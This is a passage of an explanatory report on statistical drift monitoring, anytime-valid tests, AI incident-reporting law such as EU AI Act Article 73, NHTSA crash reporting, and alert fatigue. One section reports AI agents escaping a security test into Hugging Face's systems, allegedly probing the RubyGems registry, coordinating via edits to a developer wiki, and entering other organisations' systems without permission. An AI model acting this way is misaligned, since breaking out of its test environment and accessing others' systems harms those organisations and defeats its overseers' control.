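| Cumulative sum | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Weighted moving average | 465 | 10.4 | 2.4 |

The cumulative sum produces fewer false alarms than the control chart and detects the small shift four times as fast, but it is slightly slower to detect large shifts. According to the chapter, engineers often run both.

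At the bank, the share of applications without an income figure normally varies by about 0.7 percentage points from hour to hour. If a minor fault raised the share from 2% to 2.7%, a cumulative sum would detect the change after about ten hours, a control chart after about 44 hours, and the bank's fixed threshold of 5% after about six days. The fixed threshold is still the right one for the web form fault, which raised the share to 12%.

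With a cumulative sum, engineers can also reduce false alarms without adding much delay. Raising the alarm level from 5 to 6 nearly triples the time between false alarms, to about 1,290 checks, and adds only two checks to the delay. With hourly readings on 14 inputs, that would cut false alarms from 0.7 to 0.26 a day. After a repair, the engineers can start the sum at 2.5 instead of zero, in case the repair didn't work. This shortens the delay for a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 checks to 6.4, and reduces the time between false alarms only from 465 checks to 430.

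All these figures assume that the baseline is accurate and the readings are normally distributed. Response times are not normally distributed, because a few are very long. The documentation for SigmaXL, a statistics program, describes a simulation with strongly skewed data in which a control chart raised a false alarm about every 55 checks instead of every 370. A cumulative sum set to the same 370-check interval raised one about every 161 checks. Charting the logarithm of the response time, or an average over many requests, reduces the problem.

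### Tests that stay valid at any time

A control chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising one, however long monitoring lasts and however often somebody checks the result. Farran explains them as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the bank starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the share of applications without an income figure has risen from 2% to 4%. Each application without an income multiplies the capital by 0.04 ÷ 0.02, or 2. Each application with one multiplies it by 0.96 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.98. If the true share is still 2%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the bank can't expect to gain. A result that Jean Ville published in 1939 then limits how often luck alone can make the capital large:

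chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

If the bank raises an alert when the capital reaches 20, the chance that it will ever raise a false one is at most 5%. The bank doesn't need any further correction for repeated checks.

The delay depends on how fast the capital grows once something has changed. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the approximation

delay ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ average growth in the logarithm of the capital per case

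With a 1% limit and growth of 0.05 per case, detection takes about ln(100) ÷ 0.05, or 92 cases. If the bank's true share of missing incomes is 4%, the growth is 0.0079 per application, and the capital reaches 20 after about 380 applications, or just under an hour. The fixed 5% threshold would take more than five hours on average to catch the same fault.

This calculation assumes that the fault begins when the betting does. While nothing is wrong, the capital shrinks, and after one normal day it would be so small that the bank would need about 8,000 applications from the faulty period to get it back to 1. Farran's solution divides the starting capital among many bets, one beginning at each case, with smaller stakes for later ones. A bet that starts at case number t has to grow to t × (t + 1) × 20 to set off the alarm on its own. Because the guarantee has no end date, a fault that begins after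 10,000 applications takes about 2,700 more applications, or nearly seven hours, to detect.

A less demanding version starts a new bet of 1 at every case and adds up the values of all the bets. The sum will eventually trigger a false alarm, but with a threshold of A, the average wait for one is at least A cases. With a threshold of 300,000, or at most about one false alarm a month on average, the bank would notice the fault after about 1,600 applications, or four hours.

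The bet also has to suit the change. If the share of missing incomes rises only to 3%, the bank's capital grows a tenth as fast, and at 2.9% it barely grows. Farran's monitor learns its bets from the data instead. In tests on artificial data, it detected drift about as often as the best of seven standard detectors, but took much longer when the drift affected only part of the inputs' range.

For several indicators, *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) recommends averaging the capitals, which remains valid even if the indicators are related. This removes the need for a separate correction, but not the added delay. If only one of 14 capitals grows, it has to reach 280 to lift the average to 20, the same as under Bonferroni. The bank's delay from a fresh start would rise from about 380 applications to 710.

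### How these tests perform on AI systems

Such tests suit model judges, because a provider can change the underlying model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had a judge repeatedly score 200 fixed answers that people had already graded. Since the answers never change, any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge. In each run, the judge handled 1,200 items and rescored one of the fixed answers after every fifth item. In some runs, Li replaced the judge at item 300 with a newer, more lenient model.

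Li compared three tests over 60 runs, once with assistant answers and once with text summaries. The first was a conventional test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score. The second was Page–Hinkley, a relative of the cumulative sum, and Li set its threshold using 60 separate runs without a change. The third, an anytime-valid test, limited the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

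| Test | Runs with a false alarm (answers / summaries) | Change detected | Median delay in items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test, repeated | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 130 / 168 |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 555 / 550 |
| Anytime-valid | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 498 / 555 |

The conventional test looks fastest because it raises alarms too easily. On the assistant answers, it raised its alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 runs. The anytime-valid test needed about 100 rescored answers to detect the new judge. When the change was a much stricter scoring prompt instead of a new model, it needed 370 items for the answers and 205 for the summaries.

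An agent's run is also checked repeatedly if a second model, called a verifier, scores it after each step. *E-valuator* (2025) turns those scores into a sequential test. The test kept false alarms within the chosen limit on every dataset, while using the raw scores directly sometimes produced too many. A simpler method that recalibrated the raw scores also stayed within the limit but detected fewer failed runs.

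Delays are far longer where outcomes arrive slowly. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) studied models that predict which mortgage borrowers will repay early. A fall in interest rates makes many people repay early, and a monitor should distinguish this from a decline in the model's ability to tell borrowers apart. In simulations with 4,000 loans a month, Xu weakened the link between scores and outcomes in month 49. A restarted sum of bets, with its threshold set by simulation, detected the change in 99% of runs after a median of 45 months. A cumulative sum detected it in every run after 16 months, but raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the overall repayment rate had changed.

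Xu also tested the PSI at its usual thresholds, and it raised an alarm in every run in which the link between scores and outcomes stayed the same. The mix of scores in these simulations changed in cycles, so the index was responding to real changes that had no bearing on the model's quality. On real US mortgages, a model with a constant link reproduced 78% of the month-to-month variance in AUC between 2004 and 2015. Most of the movement in AUC therefore came from chance and changes in the loans.

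The guarantee of an anytime-valid test holds only if normal data behave as the test assumes, but loan applications on a Monday differ from those on a Sunday, and one busy hour tends to follow another. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) applied tests of this family to real streams of forecasts, and they raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold. The automatic response to these alarms caused the damage. The paper recommends that anyone relying on such a guarantee also report how many alarms the monitor raises on clean data. The bank could replay a past month without known faults through its 14 cumulative sums. If they raise five false alarms a day instead of the predicted 0.26, the engineers should correct the baseline for the time of day and the day of the week before they let the monitor send alerts to anyone's phone.

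## Events that must be reported to authorities

The bank chooses its own alert thresholds, but legislators decide when it must report a problem to an authority. They define which events count, set a deadline for reporting them, and name the recipient. As with the bank's monitors, a definition that is too wide produces more reports than officials can read, while one that is too narrow means they hear about a fault only after it has done serious damage.

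### Article 73 of the AI Act

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which are those where the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table. The deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026.

| Harm | Latest report, counted from awareness of the incident |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment | 15 days |
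| Breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

These deadlines are the latest a provider can report. It must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely, so a bank that confirms the cause on the second day can't wait until the fifteenth. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects the system was the cause.

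The definition covers harm that has happened but leaves out near misses, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out. If loan officers catch every wrong refusal before it reaches a customer, the bank does not have to report the fault, however serious it was.

The reporting period under Article 73 starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the bank bought its model, the supplier could lose days of that period because the bank was slow to report the incident to it. Article 73 does not explain how certain a company must be before it counts as aware. Under the Commission's interpretation of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, a manufacturer is aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience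 Act* (2026). If authorities read Article 73 in the same way, an alert that nobody has examined would not start the reporting period, though a bank that left alerts unread for weeks probably could not use this as a defence.

The first report may be incomplete, as long as a complete one follows. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before investigating in any way that alters the system and could obscure the causes. Engineers should therefore save the faulty version and its logs before repairing it.

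The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not they have acted on it.

Article 73 requires providers of systems such as lending models to report only breaches of fundamental rights if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting obligations on them. A bank that already reports technology failures to its financial supervisor may qualify for this exception. The exception also covers medical devices.

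### Guidance and starting dates

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these duties by 2 August 2025. It consulted on a draft and a reporting template from 26 September to 7 November (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025), but does not appear to have published a final version.

Under the draft, the causal link can be indirect, according to Seghir and van den Broek, two advisers at the consulting firm RSM. For example, a model's output might nudge a person towards a harmful decision. A bank would therefore still have a duty to report a wrong loan refusal even if a loan officer had signed it.

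The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page gives a starting date of 2 August 2026. But in July 2026 legislators postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, which do not apply yet. Article 73 therefore seems to apply already, but there are no high-risk systems for it to cover. Post-market monitoring under Article 72 has the same problem. For a new lending model, the reporting duty starts in practice in December 2027.

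### From an alert to a report

Most organisations sort their incidents by severity. The table shows a scale the bank could use for its lending model, with the legal check for each level.

| Level | Meaning | Example | Check under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No customer affected | Officers notice missing incomes before any decision goes out | Record the event; no report |
| 2 | Customers affected, quickly put right | The model refuses 40 applicants because of a data error, and the bank reverses the decisions the next day | Usually no report, unless the errors fall on a protected group |
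| 3 | Serious loss, or a possible breach of rights | Wrongful refusals concentrated among people with foreign credit histories | A lawyer decides within a day; 15 days at most, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| 4 | Danger to life, or failure of an essential service | A fault spreads from the lending software and stops the bank's payments | 10 days after a death; 2 days if the disruption is serious and irreversible |

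Companies tend to rank incidents by size, while Article 73 sorts them by kind of harm. A six-hour payment outage is an emergency for the bank, but it may not be reportable because it is reversible. A few refusals based on ethnic origin might rank only at level 2 because of their number and still breach fundamental rights. So the bank has to check every incident that reaches customers against the legal reporting criteria, not only the highest-ranked ones.

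Suppose in 2028 the bank puts into service a new lending model that it developed itself. The model normally approves 60% of the 1,000 daily applicants with a credit history from abroad. Then an update breaks the link to foreign credit records. The software receives empty records instead of error messages, so the rate of failed lookups stays normal. The approval rate for this group falls to 30%, or about 300 extra refusals a day. The overall approval rate falls only from 60% to 57%, too little to trigger the bank's drift alert.

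| Day | What happens | Effect under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The update goes live | None, since nobody knows about the fault |
| 7 | The weekly comparison of approval rates by group raises an alert. Engineers find the cause and save the faulty version, and the duty manager sends these applicants to loan officers | The clock has probably started, so the last possible day is day 22 |
| 8 | A lawyer concludes that the refusals probably amount to discrimination by ethnic origin, which EU law prohibits in access to services | The bank must report immediately |
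| 9 | The bank files a first report with the start date, the detection date, the suspected cause and an estimate of 2,100 people affected | The authority has until day 16 to take measures, and informs the bodies that protect fundamental rights |
| 30 | The bank has scored all affected applications again and files the complete report | The authority can check the correction |

If the bank lent in several countries and the refusals counted as a widespread infringement, the reporting deadline would be day 9 instead of day 22. The bank would have two days to find the cause, get legal advice and write the report. It can meet that deadline only if it has already decided who may send a report without waiting for a committee.

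Authorities must also decide when to move an AI incident from national handling to international coordination. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for this decision. They propose eight, based on EU and Californian rules and on incident frameworks in other industries.

### Rules for general-purpose and frontier models

Article 73 covers only providers of high-risk systems, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bank's customer assistant, which answers questions about accounts, would not normally count as high-risk. Separately, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models.

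The EU's voluntary code of practice defines that phrase in specific numbers of days. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant part.

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). California and New York have since passed laws for developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models. New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The table also includes the crash reporting order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), because it has been in force since 2021.

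| Rule | Events | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | The harms listed above, from high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware | Market surveillance authority |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 10 or 15 days, and 5 for breaches, after the provider learns that its model was involved | AI Office, and national authorities where applicable |
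| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights (its learned parameters); harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
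| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as in California | 72 hours, as the state announced when the governor signed the law | New York State |
| NHTSA crash order | Crashes on public roads with an automated system switched on in the last 30 seconds | 5 days after notice of a severe crash; the 15th of the following month for lesser ones | NHTSA |

The code has the most detailed procedure for what follows the first report. Providers update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. They may combine several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadline for the first incident, so the number of reports is not a reliable count of incidents. Providers also include any patterns that seem connected to the incident, such as data on near misses, but a near miss alone does not require a report.

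California's definition includes one event that requires no injury, a model deceiving its developer. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether these conditions are met, and outsiders will not normally see the cases it decides not to report.

### What OpenAI reported in 2026

Three incidents at OpenAI show how much reporting depends on the definition of a reportable incident. In one, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI notified the European Commission, a spokesman confirmed on 23 July (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*).

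Independent researchers revealed two earlier incidents. They say that in May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission knew about the case but had received no formal report on it. It adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported, and that OpenAI may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

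The other case involved DseWiki, a German website for developers, which agents used as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. The researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported it. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, speaking about this incident, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the DseWiki case. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report.

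Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that specialists therefore doubt the Act applies, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

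In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. After the Hugging Face case, Anthropic had searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. It would not have known about them without that search, so a reporting duty that begins when a company becomes aware of an incident places the lightest burden on companies that don't look.

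### A regulator that raised its trigger

NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and brakes while the driver stays engaged. Under the order, manufacturers and operators have notice of a crash as soon as they receive information about it from any source, including a media report or a lawsuit, even if they have not verified it. This definition leaves much less room for dispute than the word "aware" in Article 73 of the EU AI Act.

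NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective 16 June. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* and *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describe the changes.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within 1 day, update within 10 | Report within 5 days, update only when important details change |
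| Airbag deployed | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 5 days, both kinds of system | 5 days, automated driving systems only |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| Month without crashes | Report confirming this | No report |
| Several companies know of one crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

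The case for the longer deadline for reporting crashes is strong. The one-day rule required companies to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, yet NHTSA often did not follow up for several days. Companies usually contacted the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes anyway. Duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. NHTSA now estimates the reporting burden at 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319, though part of the decrease reflects better estimates and more experienced staff.

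The case for dropping minor crashes is weaker. NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports and considers those about minor damage less likely to lead to further action. But suppose a fleet of robotaxis tends to brake for no reason, and other cars hit them from behind at low speed. The operator no longer has to report these crashes if the damage is below $1,000, so NHTSA may not learn of the fault until someone goes to hospital. The agency acknowledges that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash while stationary, and relies on complaints and media reports to learn of crashes that operators don't have to report. If a company reports no crashes in a month, NHTSA cannot tell from that alone whether it had none or failed to report them.

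NHTSA kept its crash-reporting order unchanged in May 2026 after a consultation. Consumer Reports had called mandatory reporting essential to the agency's work in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to argue about its scope.

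### Low triggers and high triggers

Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over which AI incidents companies should report. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total, but someone then has to read all those reports.

Suppose 20 banks use the same supplier's lending model. A defect causes one incident per bank each month, and one in 50 of these incidents does serious harm. If the banks report only serious harm, the authority waits two and a half months on average for its first report, which doesn't show that the other 19 banks have the same defect. If they report every incident, the authority receives 20 reports about the defect in the first month. But if each bank also sends 100 minor reports a month about other matters, those 20 are hard to find among 2,020. Reviewing all of them at half an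 hour each would occupy about seven officials full-time.

Authorities could spot repeated faults more easily if companies reported severe incidents individually within days and minor ones monthly, as counts by supplier, model version and type of fault. Twenty incidents with the same version number in a set of 2,020 would then stand out without anyone reading every description. NHTSA's order already requires fast reports for some incidents and monthly reports for others, although the monthly reports are still individual forms. The AI Act requires only the fast reports, so an authority will learn about minor incidents only if it asks for the provider's monitoring records.

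### Time to detection and calibration

Every deadline in the comparison starts when a company learns something about the fault, rather than when the fault begins. In the lending case, the bank could report within two days of the alert and 2,100 people would still have been refused. Sidhu and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations set targets for the mean time to detection, the average delay between the start of an incident and its discovery. The targets should be stricter for riskier systems, and missing one should have a consequence fixed in advance, such as an external audit.

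They give no figures, but the bank can work out its own. If it wants a fault of this kind to affect no more than about 500 people, it has less than two days to notice one that affects 300 a day. A weekly comparison by group is too slow, but a daily one would be enough, because chance moves the approval rate of 1,000 applicants by only about 1.5 percentage points, and this fault moved it by 30.

The mean is a flawed target because it includes only incidents that somebody has found. If the bank finds nine faults after one day each, its mean is one day, even while a tenth fault goes unnoticed. If the bank finds that fault after 200 days, the mean rises to about 21 days. The bank should therefore report the longest delay as well. It should also count faults that people noticed before automated monitors did. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people,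 not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

One recommendation is that organisations write down how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate, and record how many of each occur. They should recalibrate alert thresholds on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after a model update, a change to a safety filter or a marked shift in the data. They should log and validate each change. Software may group or suppress repeated alerts, but it must never hide severe alerts or new types of anomaly.

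Sidhu and colleagues drew these guidelines from standards and earlier research and did not test them in operation. Recording misses will be the hardest part, because the bank knows only about those that are discovered later. For reportable events, the bank could replay past faults, such as the broken link to foreign credit records, and count the days until an alert reaches someone who can decide whether to file a report.

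## Why alerts overwhelm the people who receive them

An alert is useful only if somebody has time to review it. At its sensitive setting, the bank's lending monitor raises about 109 alerts a day, and each takes 15 minutes to review. Finding nine serious errors therefore takes about 27 hours of work, more than three people can do in an eight-hour shift. With too few reviewers, the queue grows every day.

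| Reviewers | Alerts they can examine a day | Added to the queue each day | Queue after 20 working days | Wait for an alert raised then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 77 | 1,540 | 48 working days |
| 2 | 64 | 45 | 900 | 14 working days |
| 3 | 96 | 13 | 260 | 3 working days |
| 4 | 128 | None on an average day | Short, after busy days only | Usually the same day |

The waits apply if reviewers take alerts in order of arrival. By the time a single reviewer reached an alert from the twentieth day, the bank would have paid out the loan or lost the applicant. Four reviewers keep up only if they work every day. If applications also arrive at weekends, the monitor raises 763 alerts a week, but four people working five days can examine only 640, so the bank needs a fifth reviewer.

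A reviewer who tries to clear all 109 alerts in one shift has 4.4 minutes for each. A careful reviewer gets through only 32 alerts and finds, on average, between two and three of the nine errors, so skimming the whole list finds more if the reviewer still recognises at least 30% of the errors at that speed. The bank cannot tell from its log whether reviewers do, because a wrong "no problem" looks the same as a right one.

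Staff can also shorten the queue by ignoring some alerts or switching them off, as OpenAI did with paging for its internal coding agent. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan paused the alerts from its sepsis prediction model. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, nurses had reported too many alerts. Correct alerts also take up staff time, and some of these may well have been correct, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died.

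### Four causes of overload

| Cause | Example at the bank | What to count in the alert log |
|---|---|---|
| Low precision | 100 of the 109 daily alerts concern applications without a serious error | Alerts that turn out to be false |
| Duplicates | The renamed form field sets off five indicators every hour for eight hours, so one fault produces 40 alerts | Alerts per separate fault |
| No action needed | Applicants' incomes shift because of an advertising campaign that the bank planned | Correct alerts that people close without doing anything |
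| Wrong recipient | The lending engineers hear that credit records are out of date, but another department runs the nightly update | Alerts that the recipient forwards, and the time this takes |

Low precision is partly deliberate. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, designers of safety alarms usually set thresholds low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. But low precision does not always mean a heavy load. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* covers 315 collision warnings that a West African air traffic system raised over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them false, a precision of 0.6%, but the system raised only about one warning a day. Controllers had time to look at each one, so the danger was that they would stop believing the warnings.

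Duplicates can make precision look better than it is. Suppose the bank's engineers receive the 40 alerts about the form field and ten false alarms in the same week. The alerts' precision is 80%, but only one of the 11 separate issues the engineers investigated was a real fault. Repeats are also common in medicine. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied alerts to 112 primary-care clinicians in New York. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders about recommended care and 32% of drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already received about the same patient that year.

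An alert can be accurate and still need no action. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts at US air traffic control centres handling en route aircraft were nuisances. They based the estimate partly on how often and when controllers responded, so it may include some alerts that controllers were wrong to ignore.

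Alerts go to the wrong person when one team's fault first shows up in another team's system. In four of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues ran, machine learning teams had investigated odd results that came from data or settings another team managed. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 30 of the 94 sources report unclear responsibilities or missing skills, twice as many as the 15 that report problems with alert quality or thresholds.

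### What people who run AI systems report

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a 25-question survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries about monitoring and its difficulties. The researchers recruited 63 through LinkedIn and X and 28 through a paid survey panel. About half of the respondents had three years' experience or less, and more than three-quarters lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States.

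Survey participants raised alert fatigue in their answers to one open question about the challenges of monitoring. About 31 people, or 34% of participants, answered the question, and the team sorted their answers into four themes. The survey doesn't give a percentage for alert fatigue.

| Theme | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work and cost | 40% | Learning and adapting tools, computing costs, alert fatigue from false alarms |
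| Setting up monitors | 31% | Choosing metrics, setting alert thresholds, noisy alerts |
| Connecting tools to the system | 21% | Automating the flow of data to the monitors |
| Data quality and availability | 8% | Missing correct answers, privacy |

Even if everyone grouped under the first theme had complained of alert fatigue, that would be only about 12 people. The survey is therefore evidence that some practitioners find thresholds hard to set and false alarms tiring, but it cannot show how common either problem is.

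For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine learning engineers who worked on applications such as chatbots, autonomous vehicles and finance. Many put alerts on every input and every prediction. As the number of metrics grew, so did the false alarms, and people began to silence alerts, at the risk of missing a real drop in performance. One engineer, who ignored most alerts, estimated that 90% needed no immediate action and could recall only one time in years when somebody had to get up at night to fix a problem.

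Alerts that overwhelm a new engineer can be useful to an experienced one. At one company, new engineers panicked during their first two turns on call because they did not know where to look, so new engineers there now start by shadowing a colleague. Experienced engineers preferred to see all the alerts and filter them themselves. They knew the usual pattern of false alarms and could learn something about the system's health from it. This knowledge is easily lost when engineers leave. Five interviewees described colleagues struggling to understand limits that a departed engineer had set by hand.

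All of this is self-reported, and none of it measures whether people miss more real problems as alerts increase. An engineer who ignores an alert often never finds out whether it pointed to a real problem. Research on tools provides little of the missing evidence. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool, and two of them tested it in a user study.

### Evidence from hospitals

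Hospitals have long kept records of alerts. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) found that in two county emergency departments, the original version was about as good as random alerts at not flagging patients without sepsis. Epic released a revised model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025.

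*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. About 3% of the visits involved sepsis. The team set the threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis. The model calculates a new score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the precision of these scores depends on how soon sepsis has to follow for an alert to count as correct.

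| An alert counts as correct if sepsis follows | Precision | Alerts to examine per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 2% to 4% | 24 to 69 |
| Within 12 hours | 3% to 5% | 21 to 35 |
| At any time in the hospital stay | 13% to 26% | 4 to 8 |

A hospital could truthfully quote any of these rows. The last row is the right one for deciding whom to put on a watch list, but the first is closer to what a nurse experiences when interrupting other work because sepsis may be imminent.

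The revised model is clearly better than the original. When each patient counts once, 13% to 26% of those it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original. The team also simulated muting further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but precision stayed low because muting removes duplicates without helping the model distinguish patients who will develop sepsis from those who won't. Thresholds also did not transfer well between health systems. To flag 60% of patients, they needed cut-offs ranging from 14 to 37 on a scale from 0 to 100, so a system that used another's cut-off could get far more alerts or miss many more patients.

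Trying to avoid alert overload can also lead to missed cases. Clinicians at one hospital stopped engaging with a rule-based sepsis tool because it raised so many false alarms. For its successor, the team chose a cut-off meant to avoid alert fatigue. According to *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, the new tool flagged 76% of sepsis patients, just short of the 80% target.

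These evaluations count alerts and patients but include little about how staff respond. The heaviest loads are in intensive care. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses there deal with 150 to 400 bedside monitor alarms per patient per day, and that 86% to 99.5% are false. A nurse with two such patients would hear an alarm every two to five minutes. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, another study of intensive care, found that nurses silenced, ignored, delayed or deactivated 61% of alarms without dealing with the cause. After the hospital introduced a manual on handling alarms, the share was still 53%.

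Ancker and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of volume, using 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts from January 2010 to June 2013. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. If the same relation held within visits, the total number of accepted reminders would peak at about three per visit and then fall, because 3 × 0.7³ is 1.03 but 5 × 0.7⁵ is 0.84. The median clinician received 3.2 per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of repeats rose by five percentage points.

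Other results in the study fit the idea of overload less well. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and those who received more drug alerts were more likely to. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although the paper cites another study in which the response to one kind of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The study also compares clinicians with one another, and they may differ in ways the data do not capture.

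A low acceptance rate, like the loan officers' override rate, does not prove that anyone missed a real problem. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that clinicians at two academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. If the alerts became less accurate over those years, overriding more of them was reasonable.

### Do more false alarms always lower the response?

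Many people assume that any increase in false alarms makes recipients less responsive, a pattern researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Several experiments support this. In driving simulators, people tended to comply less with collision warnings that were often false, and in one study they also reacted more slowly to real dangers.

In other experiments, the reliability of alerts had little effect on whether people responded to them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes a test in which participants ignored sound cues about road hazards whether or not the cues were fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed much the same as false alarm rates varied. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

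The best evidence that false alerts don't always make people ignore true ones or respond to them late comes from air traffic control. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data around 497 conflict alerts from real operations, 47% of which were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft came too close together no more often. Only about 260 of the alerts were true, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

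Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which may explain the result. They were already watching the aircraft on radar, so they could check a warning in seconds and did not depend on it. A loan reviewer has not been following the application and needs 15 minutes to check it, so the bank should not count on its reviewers staying as responsive as the controllers did.

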